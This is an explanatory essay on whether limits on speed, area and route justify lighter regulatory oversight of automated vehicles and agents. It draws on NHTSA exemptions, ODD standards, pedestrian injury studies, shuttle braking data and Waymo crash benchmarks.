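# Do limits on speed, area and route justify lighter oversight of AI agents?

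## What is a domain restriction, and why would it earn lighter oversight?

A domain restriction is a limit on where, when, how fast or on what tasks an automated system may operate. Under many rules for automated machines, the regulator requires less oversight if the developer accepts such limits. Oversight here means any check on a deployed system, from approval before launch to the power to stop it afterwards.

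The European Union's drone rules allow lighter oversight of flights that stay within set limits. In the lightest category, called "open", a person may fly a drone without prior authorisation and without filing an operational declaration. According to EASA's *How do I determine I fall under the 'open' category?*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency, the drone must fly no higher than 120 metres, stay within sight of the pilot or an observer, carry no dangerous goods and drop nothing. A privately built one must also weigh less than 25 kg. Riskier flights fall into a "specific" category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation, or a "certified" one, where the authorities certify both the aircraft and the operator. This is called tiered regulation, in which the regulator sorts systems into classes and demands more of the classes it thinks riskier. The European Commission's *Commission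 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which set up the tiers, ties their requirements to the level of risk, the aircraft and the area of operation.

Officials use height and weight as proxies for the danger of each flight because they are easier to observe. This makes the rules predictable and easy to follow, since a pilot can read a height off a screen and know which class applies. How well the rules work depends on how closely the proxies track the risk.

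The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has made a related deal with Zoox, an Amazon company that builds robotaxis (driverless taxis) without steering wheels. Zoox won an exemption for demonstration rides in August 2025, as Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* (2025) reported. NHTSA's letter to the company allowed the vehicles only on listed routes and in listed areas, held them to posted speed limits and prohibited charging fares. The vehicle can reach 75 miles per hour, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), so its speed was restricted by the terms of the letter rather than by its design.

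### Agents and levels of automation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction, whether it drives a vehicle, as a robotaxi does, or operates software. The term has no settled definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a working definition from Singapore's governance framework that lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal the user sets. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts, adds that agents act across multiple domains and with limited external control. A domain restriction considerably narrows the range of domains but may leave external control just as limited. For example, a shuttle confined to a single street may have nobody watching it. *Levels of Autonomy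 for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats limiting a software agent's tools and limiting its independence from the user as separate choices.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale of independence for road vehicles. At Level 2, partial driving automation, commonly called driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over, so someone must stay ready. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to safety by itself, within its domain. Only Level 5 has no limits on its domain.

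The level therefore doesn't measure how wide the domain is. A shuttle that drives slowly around a campus and a robotaxi that serves a whole city can both be Level 4, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently needs a separate description of what each may do.

### Designed conditions and actual conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which a developer designed an automated driving system, including roads, speeds, weather, area and time of day. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) uses a deliberately simple example in which the system may operate on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. Each of these three conditions is true or false at a given time *t* and place (*x*, *y*), and the vehicle is inside its ODD only while all three are true.

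A geofence is a boundary drawn on a map that a system must stay inside or outside, so it checks only the system's position. If a pedestrian walks onto Shakeri's motorway, the vehicle has left its ODD without crossing any boundary on the map. Running under conditions outside the design or the approval is out-of-domain operation, wherever the vehicle is. A fixed route has the same gap, because the traffic on it changes by the minute. In a report on low-speed automated vehicles in public transport, the US National Academies describe fixed-route service as travel on a set path between end points, with stops along the way, and note that the vehicles may run in dedicated lanes or in mixed traffic.

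ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard for writing operational design domains (ODDs), distinguishes the ODD from the conditions a vehicle actually meets. The target operational domain is the set of real-world conditions in which the operator means to deploy the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it at a given moment. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain, so it calls for a fallback when the system leaves its ODD.

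Under the standard, limits can depend on one another. In one of its examples, a system may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, so a car travelling at a steady 60 km/h leaves its domain when a shower starts. The manufacturer also has discretion over where the boundary lies and can, for instance, define the ODD to include up to two minutes of heavy rain. The party that stands to gain lighter oversight from a restriction may therefore also be the one that words it. The wording matters because a zone named in an ODD includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes something. A developer who writes only "downtown" is claiming that the system can handle roadworks there, and robotaxis have driven into construction zones, which casts doubt on such a claim.

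*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which examines automated trucks running between freight hubs, calls exits from the ODD "inevitable when operating in an open context". After an exit, the truck must reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a safe stop, for a vehicle that cannot continue. If heavy snow causes the exit, the truck has to measure the snowfall correctly, classify the reading as an exit and carry out the stop. A failure at any of these steps leaves it driving in snow it cannot handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that if something breaks after an unnoticed exit, it may be a matter of luck whether the vehicle can still stop safely. Near a boundary, the vehicle might leave and re-enter its ODD many times unnoticed, for example if the limit is a network delay of 250 milliseconds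 and the real delay hovers around that value.

In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety-assurance programme at the University of York, Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A speed cap or a map is not evidence that the vehicle can detect when it has left its domain or reach a safe state afterwards.

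### The parts of oversight

"Lighter oversight" can mean reducing one or more of several kinds of oversight. Prior approval is permission that a developer needs before it deploys. Testing gathers evidence on a track, in simulation or on the road. Live supervision means a human can step in while the system runs. The National Academies found that safety operators on some low-speed shuttles had instructions to drive left turns by hand. Monitoring collects data on ordinary operation, and incident reporting covers what went wrong. The power to restrict or stop the system backs up all of these.

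A regulator can relax one kind of oversight and tighten another, as NHTSA did when it let Zoox charge for rides in July 2026. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* frees the company from portions of eight vehicle standards, including those on windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists heavy conditions, including a ban on driving in adverse weather, trained remote assistants available at all times, monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, incident reports with crash data and video, and a way to order every vehicle to stop operating. Zoox must also publish maps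 of where its vehicles run. NHTSA can widen the permitted operations as the technology matures, and it can use the reports to decide whether to do so.

The first global rules for automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, move in a similar direction. They require audited safety management, continuous monitoring and on-board data recording, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative described the drafts as relying more on these measures and on a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

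A narrow domain gives the strongest reason to relax testing, because a shuttle with one route has fewer junctions to get wrong and its developer can try all of them. The reason to relax monitoring is the weakest, because if lighter oversight depends on the system staying within its limits, the regulator needs to know whether it does, and a system has more ways to leave a narrower domain.

### How a limit acts on risk

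Risk is the product of three factors:

risk = exposure × chance of a harmful event × severity

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as hours driven or people within reach. Chance is the likelihood of a harmful event per unit of exposure, and severity is how much harm the event does. The common restrictions act on different ones of these factors.

| Limit | Main factor | Why it might help |
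|---|---|---|
| Top speed | Severity, and partly chance | A slower vehicle hits with less energy and needs less room to stop |
| Geofence | Chance | The system avoids places it handles badly |
| Fixed route | Chance | The developer can test the whole path |
| Time of day or weather | Chance | Sensors and tyres work in easier conditions |
| Ban on flying over people | Exposure | Fewer people are underneath if the drone falls |
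| Weight limit | Severity | A lighter drone does less damage |
| Cap on fleet size | Exposure | Fewer vehicles are on the road |

Because the factors multiply, an increase in one can cancel a reduction in another. A shuttle that drives slowly enough to halve the severity of a collision, but spends three times as long among pedestrians, carries one and a half times the risk. A cap on fleet size reduces the total harm in a city, but not the risk to a person standing in front of one of the vehicles.

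The table also assumes that the limits hold. An invented example shows how much depends on that. Let r_in be the expected harm per hour inside the domain, r_out the expected harm per hour outside it, and q the share of operating time that the system spends outside. Then

harm per hour = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out

If r_in is 1, r_out is 50 and q is 2%, time inside the domain contributes 0.98 to the risk and time outside contributes 1.00, for a total of 1.98. A breach rate of 2% therefore roughly doubles the risk, and a regulator who looked only at performance inside the domain would miss about half of the harm.

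These numbers don't come from a real fleet, and the result depends heavily on r_out. If the system detects the change and stops safely, r_out might be 5, and the total drops to 1.08. With r_out at 50, either halving q or making the system twice as safe inside its domain brings the total to 1.49, but tests run only inside the domain would detect only the second improvement. An unrestricted system that causes 1.5 units of harm per hour everywhere would do worse than the restricted one in those tests (1.5 against 1) but cause less harm in service (1.5 against 1.98).

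Lighter oversight can raise q. There may be no remote staff to pull a vehicle off a flooding street, or no monthly report to show the regulator a pattern of lane departures. A firm that expects nobody to check also has less reason to suspend a profitable service when it starts to rain. If q rises from 2% to 4% as a result, harm per hour rises by about half, to 2.96, even though the machine and its permit are unchanged. A breach rate measured under full oversight may therefore be a poor guide to the rate under lighter oversight.

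### Four tests for a proxy

A visible limit can reasonably stand in for risk if it passes four tests.

1. It tracks risk. Systems on the permitted side of the line should cause less harm than those on the other side, by enough to matter. Drone weight plausibly passes, since a heavier object does more damage when it falls.
2. It covers the hazards that matter. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly in active emergencies, as Claims Journal reported. A boundary on a map does nothing about smoke.
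3. Someone enforces it. ISO's standard explains how to write an ODD and leaves out requirements for monitoring one, so a developer can have a carefully worded domain and a vehicle that strays from it.
4. It still tracks risk once firms respond to the rule. Suppose slow vehicles have a good record partly because they have mostly run on quiet streets. Once a low top speed earns relief, firms have a reason to put slow vehicles on busy ones, and the old record may no longer apply.

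## Does a lower top speed mean lower risk?

Of the limits on speed, area and route, a low top speed has the clearest physical link to harm. A vehicle's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 15 mph it has a quarter of the energy it has at 30 mph. Once the brakes act, it also stops in a quarter of the distance. The distance it covers before the brakes act is speed multiplied by delay, so that distance only halves.

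A lower top speed can prevent some collisions as well as make others less severe. Suppose a person steps into the road 15 metres ahead of an automated vehicle that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. At 15 mph the vehicle travels 6.7 metres before braking and 3.2 metres while braking, so it stops about five metres short of the person. At 30 mph it travels 13.4 metres before braking and hits the person at about 28 mph.

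The result depends on the reaction delay, though. If the 30 mph vehicle reacts in a quarter of a second, it hits the person at about 9 mph, while a 15 mph vehicle that never detects the person hits them at 15 mph. A cap on top speed limits the maximum impact speed, but the actual impact speed also depends on how well the vehicle detects people and brakes for them.

### How injury rises with impact speed

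The chance that a struck pedestrian dies rises steeply with impact speed. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined 20 earlier studies, 15 of which measured deaths among a total of 36,138 pedestrians. Each extra kilometre per hour raised the odds of death by about 11%. The risk was 5% at 30 km/h (19 mph), 13% at 40 km/h (25 mph), 29% at 50 km/h (31 mph) and 50% at 59 km/h (37 mph).

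These percentages are probably too high. Crash databases tend to overrepresent severe crashes because minor ones may go unreported, and most of the studies didn't correct for this. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. One Japanese study supplied about 90% of the pedestrians, but leaving it out barely changed the result.

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) does correct for the excess of severe crashes, by weighting 202 recent US crashes to match the national mix of injuries. It estimates a 10% risk of death at about 50 km/h, roughly a third of the pooled estimate for that speed. But the odds of death rise by about 13% per km/h, at least as steeply as in the pooled estimate. The two studies therefore differ on the risk at any given speed but broadly agree on how much reducing speed helps.

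The table compares 15 mph with 30 mph. The stopping distances use the one-second delay from the example above, and the chances of death come from extending each study's curve to these two speeds.

| | 15 mph | 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy (15 mph = 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Stopping distance | 10 m | 26 m |
| Chance of death, Hussain and colleagues | about 3% | about 26% |
| Chance of death, Monfort and Mueller | about 0.4% | about 7% |
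| Chance of serious or fatal injury, Monfort and Mueller | about 10% | about 50% |

Low speed also makes the shape of the vehicle matter less. Monfort and Mueller compared a front end as tall as the median car's with one as tall as the median pickup truck's. At 15 mph, the chance of serious or fatal injury was 9.4% for the car and 10.8% for the pickup. At 35 mph, it was 51.8% for the car and 90.5% for the pickup. This supports using speed as a proxy for risk, because a regulator who caps speed at around 15 mph needs to know less about the type of vehicle.

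At 25 mph, the threshold in US law, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives an average pedestrian hit by an average vehicle about a one-in-three chance of serious or fatal injury. The risk rises with age, and the sample included nobody under 16, so it doesn't measure the risk to children. A small delivery robot with a soft, low front may well do less damage than the cars and trucks in the sample, but its maker would have to demonstrate that separately.

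All of these figures apply only to collisions in which the front of a vehicle hits someone. Injury curves don't measure how often those collisions happen.

### The low-speed class in US law

US law has had a class of slow vehicles with lighter safety rules since 1998, when golf cars were becoming common on public roads and had caused some deaths and serious injuries. NHTSA defines a low-speed vehicle as one with four wheels, a top speed above 20 mph but no more than 25 mph, and a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. Most other classes must meet many safety standards, but low-speed vehicles have their own short standard, No. 500, which requires basic equipment such as lamps, mirrors, a windshield, seat belts and a backup camera. Electric models built since September 2020 must also make enough noise for people to hear them coming.

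The agency's original justification in the Federal Register (1998) rested on both the vehicles' sub-25 mph top speed and "the controlled environments in which they operate", which were mostly planned communities and golf courses. Most states have since restricted where low-speed vehicles may drive, but a public street with a modest speed limit is still much less controlled than a golf course.

NHTSA has kept the limit for low-speed vehicles at 25 mph. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Medium Speed Vehicles* (2008), it denied petitions for a new class that could reach 35 mph under stricter standards. A vehicle has almost twice as much kinetic energy at 35 mph as at 25. The limit was still 25 mph in the April 2025 text in J. J. Keller's *Standard No. 500; Low-speed vehicles* (2025). It applies to the highest speed the vehicle can reach within a mile in a driving test. Such a limit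 is much easier to enforce than a promise to drive slowly, because nobody has to monitor the speed of a vehicle that can't exceed 25 mph.

The class became important for automated driving when Nuro designed a small electric delivery vehicle to fit it. The R2X, usually called the R2, carries groceries and other goods, has no seats or steering wheel, and drives itself at up to 25 mph. Nuro asked for exemptions from the rules requiring mirrors, a windshield, and a backup camera that turns off when the vehicle drives forwards. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) explains that these rules protect occupants or help a human driver see without distraction, and the R2X has neither occupants nor a driver. Exterior mirrors might also strike pedestrians. The agency granted all three requests.

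That reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't address whether the vehicle drives well. Several safety groups raised this objection. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued that a rule requiring mirrors assumes a driver who looks in them and reacts, so Nuro should have to show that its software reacts as well as a person would. NHTSA replied that under the statute it had to compare an exempt R2X with an otherwise identical one that had mirrors and a windshield. Both would use the same driving software, so its quality made no difference to the comparison.

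This reading of the statute is hard to fault, but it means the agency approved the vehicle without judging its driving. The safety groups were right that the driving was the larger question. NHTSA acknowledged that Standard No. 500 does not address automated driving competence or pedestrian safety. The standard was written mainly for the people inside a vehicle, so it does little to protect a pedestrian in front of an R2X.

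Nuro hadn't needed an exemption to remove the driver. In December 2018 it began delivering groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1, a very similar vehicle that had the mirrors and the windshield. The federal standards allowed this because low-speed vehicles, unlike most classes, don't have to have controls that a human can operate. NHTSA could still act against a defect that posed an unreasonable risk, but only if it found out about the defect. Until it issued a standing order on crash reports in 2021, it learned of crashes involving automated vehicles haphazardly, for instance from news stories, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

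The exempt R2X came with more federal oversight than the compliant R1. Nuro had to report any crash within 24 hours and send detailed data within a further seven days. It also had to report periodically for the life of the vehicles and stop the whole fleet after any cybersecurity incident that affected safety. The exemption covered at most 5,000 vehicles and expired in February 2022. NHTSA counted low speed and weight in the vehicles' favor, calling such vehicles "a low-risk platform" for improving automated driving. It still required the reports, partly to learn how the software performed.

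The low-speed class still exists, but NHTSA has moved away from fixed conditions in its thinking about automated vehicles. Under the approach it set out in July 2026, an exemption can come with an "operational authorization" matched to what the system can do at the time, which the agency can later expand or restrict. One reason it gives is that a small, slow, local deployment may grow into one with entirely different capabilities. NHTSA has also announced that it is starting work on performance requirements for automated driving. Until those exist, no federal standard tests how well a driverless vehicle drives, whatever its top speed.

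Zoox's exemption, granted the same month, followed this approach. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls it the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. That is true if "car" means a vehicle that carries people, since Nuro's exemption covered only a cargo vehicle. Zoox's vehicle carries passengers and is three times as fast as the R2X, so the agency could not rely on low speed as much.

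### Harms that remain at low speed

Passengers can be hurt without a collision. In February 2020 a driverless shuttle made by EasyMile made an emergency stop from 7.1 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from a seat to the floor. A slight deviation in the steering had triggered the stop. In response, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles across the country.

How quickly a vehicle slows determines how hard a passenger is thrown forward. If a shuttle brakes at, say, 4 metres per second squared, it stops from 7.1 mph in about 0.8 seconds and 1.3 metres. That short stopping distance makes a slow vehicle safer for people on the street, but it leaves a passenger less than a second to grab hold of something. A developer who makes the brakes more sensitive to protect pedestrians may therefore cause more falls on board. Seat belts and gentler braking for minor faults would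 help passengers much more than a lower speed limit.

One fall is weak evidence of how often such falls happen, but the case is more informative about oversight. The shuttles were imports running under research and demonstration exemptions from the usual vehicle standards, so the regulator could quickly halt passenger service at every site once a problem appeared at one. If the shuttles had also been exempt from incident reporting because of their low top speed, the other sites might have carried on as before.

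Slow vehicles can also be hit by other vehicles. In November 2017, a truck in Las Vegas backed into a shuttle made by Navya, another French company, on the shuttle's first day of public service. The shuttle had detected the truck and stopped short of it. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop further back and leave him room. It also found that the shuttle's attendant was not in a position to take manual control. A human driver might have sounded the horn or reversed, but the shuttle was programmed only to stop for an obstacle, and once it had stopped, its low top speed could not prevent the crash.

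In mixed traffic, a vehicle's low speed can lead other drivers to take risks. Researchers in Minnesota found more risky overtaking around a slow automated shuttle. Risky overtaking is a surrogate safety measure, a frequent event that researchers count because crashes are too rare to compare. The finding doesn't establish that the shuttle caused more injuries, since most risky overtaking ends without a crash, but the mechanism is plausible. A shuttle doing 12 mph on a 30 mph street holds up traffic, and some drivers behind it will overtake when it isn't safe.

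Harm of this kind is easy to miss. If an overtaking driver hits an oncoming cyclist, the shuttle may be untouched, and its operator's record will show no crash. Nuro's reporting terms had the same gap, since the company had to report only crashes that involved its own vehicle. A slow vehicle could therefore have an excellent safety record while making the street somewhat more dangerous. The risk comes from the difference between the vehicle's speed and that of the surrounding traffic, so the remedy depends on the street. On a road where everyone drives at 15 mph, a 15 mph shuttle gives drivers little reason to overtake.

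The most serious low-speed case involved a robotaxi capable of much higher speeds. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her at less than 20 mph and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. According to a 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

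Extending Monfort and Mueller's curve to a frontal impact at 7.7 mph gives about a 4% chance of serious or fatal injury. That figure doesn't apply when a car drives over someone or drags them, because the curve describes only frontal impacts. The manoeuvre was also a safety feature, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition by moving it out of traffic. The car needed to detect the person under it, whatever its speed. A cap of 15 or even 10 mph would have permitted the whole second movement.

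### Slow vehicles and slow roads

California doesn't start its largest driverless vehicles on slow roads, though a regulator might reasonably expect those to be the safest place to begin. Its 2026 rules opened the state to driverless vehicles with a gross weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules keep heavy-duty commercial vehicles off local roads with posted limits of 25 mph or less, but this ban doesn't apply to robotaxis or small delivery vehicles.

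There is an exception for trucks that have to use such a road to reach the area they are designed for. *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, from the trade magazine CCJ, describes it as covering direct routes between hubs, distribution centres, fuelling stations and other non-residential sites. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the definition of a direct route should prevent unnecessary detours through sensitive areas, such as residential ones.

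A low speed limit often means that people are nearby. Streets with a 25 mph limit tend to have driveways, parked cars and children, so a vehicle has more chances per mile to hit someone there than on a motorway with no pedestrians. In the risk formula, the low speed reduces severity, but the location increases exposure. California evidently judged that exposure was the larger concern for a heavy truck.

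Weight is much of the reason. A truck loaded to 80,000 pounds, the usual US limit on interstate highways, carries nearly ten times as much energy at 15 mph as a 3,000-pound low-speed vehicle does at 25. The extra mass makes less difference to a pedestrian in the first instant of an impact, since even a small car far outweighs a person, but it matters a great deal to anyone run over and to anything else the truck hits. The federal class limits both speed and weight, so it is a better proxy for risk than speed alone.

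States often confine low-speed vehicles to slower roads so that faster traffic doesn't run into them, but these are the same sort of streets from which California excludes trucks. The most lightly regulated vehicles may then do most of their driving where people are most likely to step out in front of them. That can still be the right policy for something small and slow, but the vehicle has to be good at noticing people, which can't be judged from its top speed.

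The same California rules let the department limit a fleet's size, speed and location, and the weather in which it operates, when public safety requires it. A speed limit is useful in such cases as a temporary measure. If a company's vehicles start braking late for pedestrians, slowing them down reduces the harm while engineers look for the fault.

### How much worse a slow vehicle could drive

The injury curves can be used to estimate how much bad driving a speed cap can offset. On the pooled estimate, a pedestrian is about nine times as likely to die when hit at 30 mph as at 15. If two vehicles capped at those speeds always hit people at top speed, the slower one could hit about nine times as many people over the same distance without killing more of them. It would take twice as long to cover that distance, so its rate of collisions per hour could be about four and a half times as high.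 A pedestrian is roughly five times as likely to be seriously injured or killed at the higher speed, so by that measure the hourly rate could be about two and a half times as high.

These wide margins are a good reason to start an unproven system at 15 mph, but they shrink quickly as the cap rises. Lowering the speed from 30 mph to 25 mph cuts the chance of death only from about 26% to 13% on the pooled estimate, and the slower vehicle takes a fifth longer to cover the same distance. Its hourly collision rate could therefore be only about 1.7 times as high before it caused as many deaths over that distance as the faster vehicle.

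The calculation favors the slow vehicle by leaving out falls on board, reckless overtaking and anyone dragged after the first impact. But it also ignores that a slower vehicle has more room to stop and should hit fewer people. Whether a system stays within its margin depends on its actual collision rate, which a regulator can learn only from tests of how the system responds to people and from reports of what happens on the street. A low top speed is a fair reason to waive the windshield requirement for a vehicle with nobody inside, and to let a trial begin with less evidence than a fast vehicle would need, but it is a poor reason to waive crash reporting.

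## Does a fixed route or a geofence mean lower risk?

A fixed route or a geofence suggests lower risk mainly because the developer has fewer places to prepare for. But even a small geofenced area can include a dangerous street.

### What a developer gains from a known route

A developer can prepare a fixed route very thoroughly, in ways that would hardly be possible across a whole city. From August 2017 to August 2018, the city of Arlington, Texas, ran an EasyMile shuttle called Milo on park paths between its stadiums and their car parks. An EasyMile engineer surveyed the route before the launch. The shuttle located itself by fixed objects, and a stretch beside a lake had too few of them, so the engineer asked for rocks along the water's edge and birdhouses along the path. The engineer also asked the city to trim grass and branches that the shuttle might mistake for obstacles.

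An advance map shows where the kerbs, signs and signals are, which makes it easier for the vehicle to detect anything that has changed. On a short route, the developer can also test the vehicle at the junctions during their busiest hours. Help is also close by. Milo had an attendant on board and a control centre monitoring it, and a technician can reach a stranded shuttle much faster on a half-mile path than in a large city.

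These benefits come from the developer's work, not from the route itself. An operator can fix a route without doing the survey or the rehearsals, and a regulator can't tell from a map whether the operator did them.

Routes also vary widely. Milo shared its path with walkers and cyclists but no other motor vehicles. The Las Vegas shuttle that a truck backed into drove in ordinary downtown traffic and crossed eight intersections. Both stayed below 15 mph on short fixed routes, so a rule based on speed and route type would apply equally to both.

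Milo finished its year without a significant safety incident, but a single shuttle drives too few miles for that to show much about its safety. At Milo's usual speed of 8 mph, a shuttle running eight hours every day would cover about 23,000 miles a year. Waymo, a robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves average about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a shuttle would average about 11 years between injury crashes. Comparing shuttle routes within a few years therefore requires counting events that happen more often than injury crashes.

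### Ten shuttle routes compared

Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis, in *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, counted hard braking at ten European sites. The shuttles belonged to SHOW, an EU-funded project that tested automated public transport in cities. The data cover 1,796 site-days (one site operating for one day) and 4,820 hard-braking events, defined as deceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared. The counts came from the vehicles' own sensors, so they didn't depend on staff reports.

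The daily average ranged from below 0.1 events in Linköping, Sweden, to above 15 in Klagenfurt, Austria. To separate the effect of speed from that of place, Sekadakis and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary much more than chance alone would produce. Here the variance of the daily counts was about 20 times their mean. The fitted model is

log(expected events per day) = −4.938 + 0.292 × average speed + 0.052 × acceleration variance + site term

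Speed is in km/h, and acceleration variance measures how unevenly the shuttle drove that day. The site term is zero for Linköping, the reference site. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the expected count, each extra km/h multiplies the count by e^0.292, or 1.34. An extra 5 km/h multiplies it by about 4.3.

The site terms convert into multiples in the same way:

| Site | Site term | Braking rate compared with Linköping |
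|---|---|---|
| Tampere | 1.455 | 4 times |
| Brno | 1.579 | 5 times |
| Les Mureaux | 2.738 | 15 times |
| Carabanchel (Madrid) | 3.262 | 26 times |
| Karlsruhe | 4.098 | 60 times |
| Trikala | 5.127 | 170 times |
| Graz | 5.962 | 390 times |
| Pörtschach | 6.057 | 430 times |
| Klagenfurt | 6.179 | 480 times |

At the same speed and smoothness, the predicted number of hard-braking events a day is about 480 times as high in Klagenfurt as in Linköping. For speed alone to produce that difference, a shuttle would have to go about 21 km/h faster (6.179 ÷ 0.292), which is nearly the full top speed of a 15 mph (24 km/h) shuttle. In the raw data, before the model separated the sites, average speed was only weakly related to braking. A regulator who knew only that each shuttle was slow and had a fixed route would have missed most of the variation in braking.

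The exact multiple of 480 is unreliable, though, because it assumes both sites ran at the whole dataset's average speed and smoothness. Under those conditions, the model predicts about 81 more events a day in Klagenfurt than in Linköping. Klagenfurt's actual average was only somewhat above 15, so its shuttles probably ran slower or more smoothly than average and rarely met those conditions. The raw averages still differ by a factor of more than 150.

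The study's marginal effects for speed and acceleration variance appear to be swapped. It reports 0.155 extra events a day for each km/h and 0.863 for each unit of acceleration variance. In a model of this form, marginal effects should be in the same ratio as the coefficients, which would give speed the larger effect.

More seriously, the model doesn't adjust the daily counts for distance. A site that ran its shuttles all day would record more braking than one that ran them for an hour, even on identical streets. The site term also includes the effects of anything else that differed between sites, such as the vehicle, its software and the operator's settings. The three sites with the highest rates are all in Austria, and Pörtschach is a few miles from Klagenfurt, so the three may have shared some of these features.

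Hard braking is also an imperfect measure of crash risk. On ordinary roads it can be a useful surrogate. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes a pair of freeway ramps in California with more than 80 crashes in ten years, where drivers braked hard at over 70 times the average rate for the state's freeways. But human drivers usually brake hard because something is in the way, while an automated shuttle may do so because its software has mistaken a branch for an obstacle. Two shuttles with equally safe routes could therefore have very different hard-braking counts.

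Suppose Klagenfurt's shuttles drove ten times as far each day as Linköping's and their software braked ten times as readily. A nearly fivefold gap would still remain, equivalent to adding about 5 km/h of speed. The study doesn't establish how dangerous any of the ten routes was, but it is good evidence that slow shuttles on fixed routes vary too much to share one level of oversight. Sekadakis and colleagues warn that a model fitted to Klagenfurt would probably overestimate the risk in Tampere or Brno. Underestimating risk is worse for safety, because an operator with a quiet record in Linköping could cite that record to argue for light oversight on a much harder route.

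### Dangerous ground inside a geofence

A robotaxi company chooses its service area partly by demand, and people tend to hail taxis in busy places and late in the evening. The company may therefore concentrate its driving in the parts of a city where crashes are most common.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, measured this for Waymo, which employs all of them. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and worked out the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates according to where 21.9 million miles of driverless Waymo trips had taken place:

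adjusted human rate = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they divided their driving among areas as the robotaxis do. Suppose humans have 2 crashes per million miles in a quiet district and 10 downtown, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their overall rate is 6. If a robotaxi does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the quiet district, the right human rate for comparison is 8.4.

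In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. The increase was 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the increase was 47% in San Francisco and 20% in Phoenix, with no clear change in Los Angeles. So in San Francisco and Phoenix, the streets Waymo drove on inside its geofence were more dangerous than the county average.

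A geofence can limit a system to safer streets, as it did when Waymo was starting out in San Francisco. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles there were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with a lower crash rate than the rest of the city, so adjusting for location initially lowered the human crash rate used for comparison. In Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where the company's early Arizona fleet was confined, the adjustment made almost no difference. As Waymo expanded, its geofences came to include streets with more crashes. A rule that relaxed oversight for any system with a geofence would treat one confined to the Sunset the same as one covering all of San Francisco.

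Crash risk also depends on the time of day. Waymo did about 41% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 12% for crashes with serious injuries, though the human data were from 2016. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since used a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks that vary by hour and day (*Do time of day and day of week matter*).

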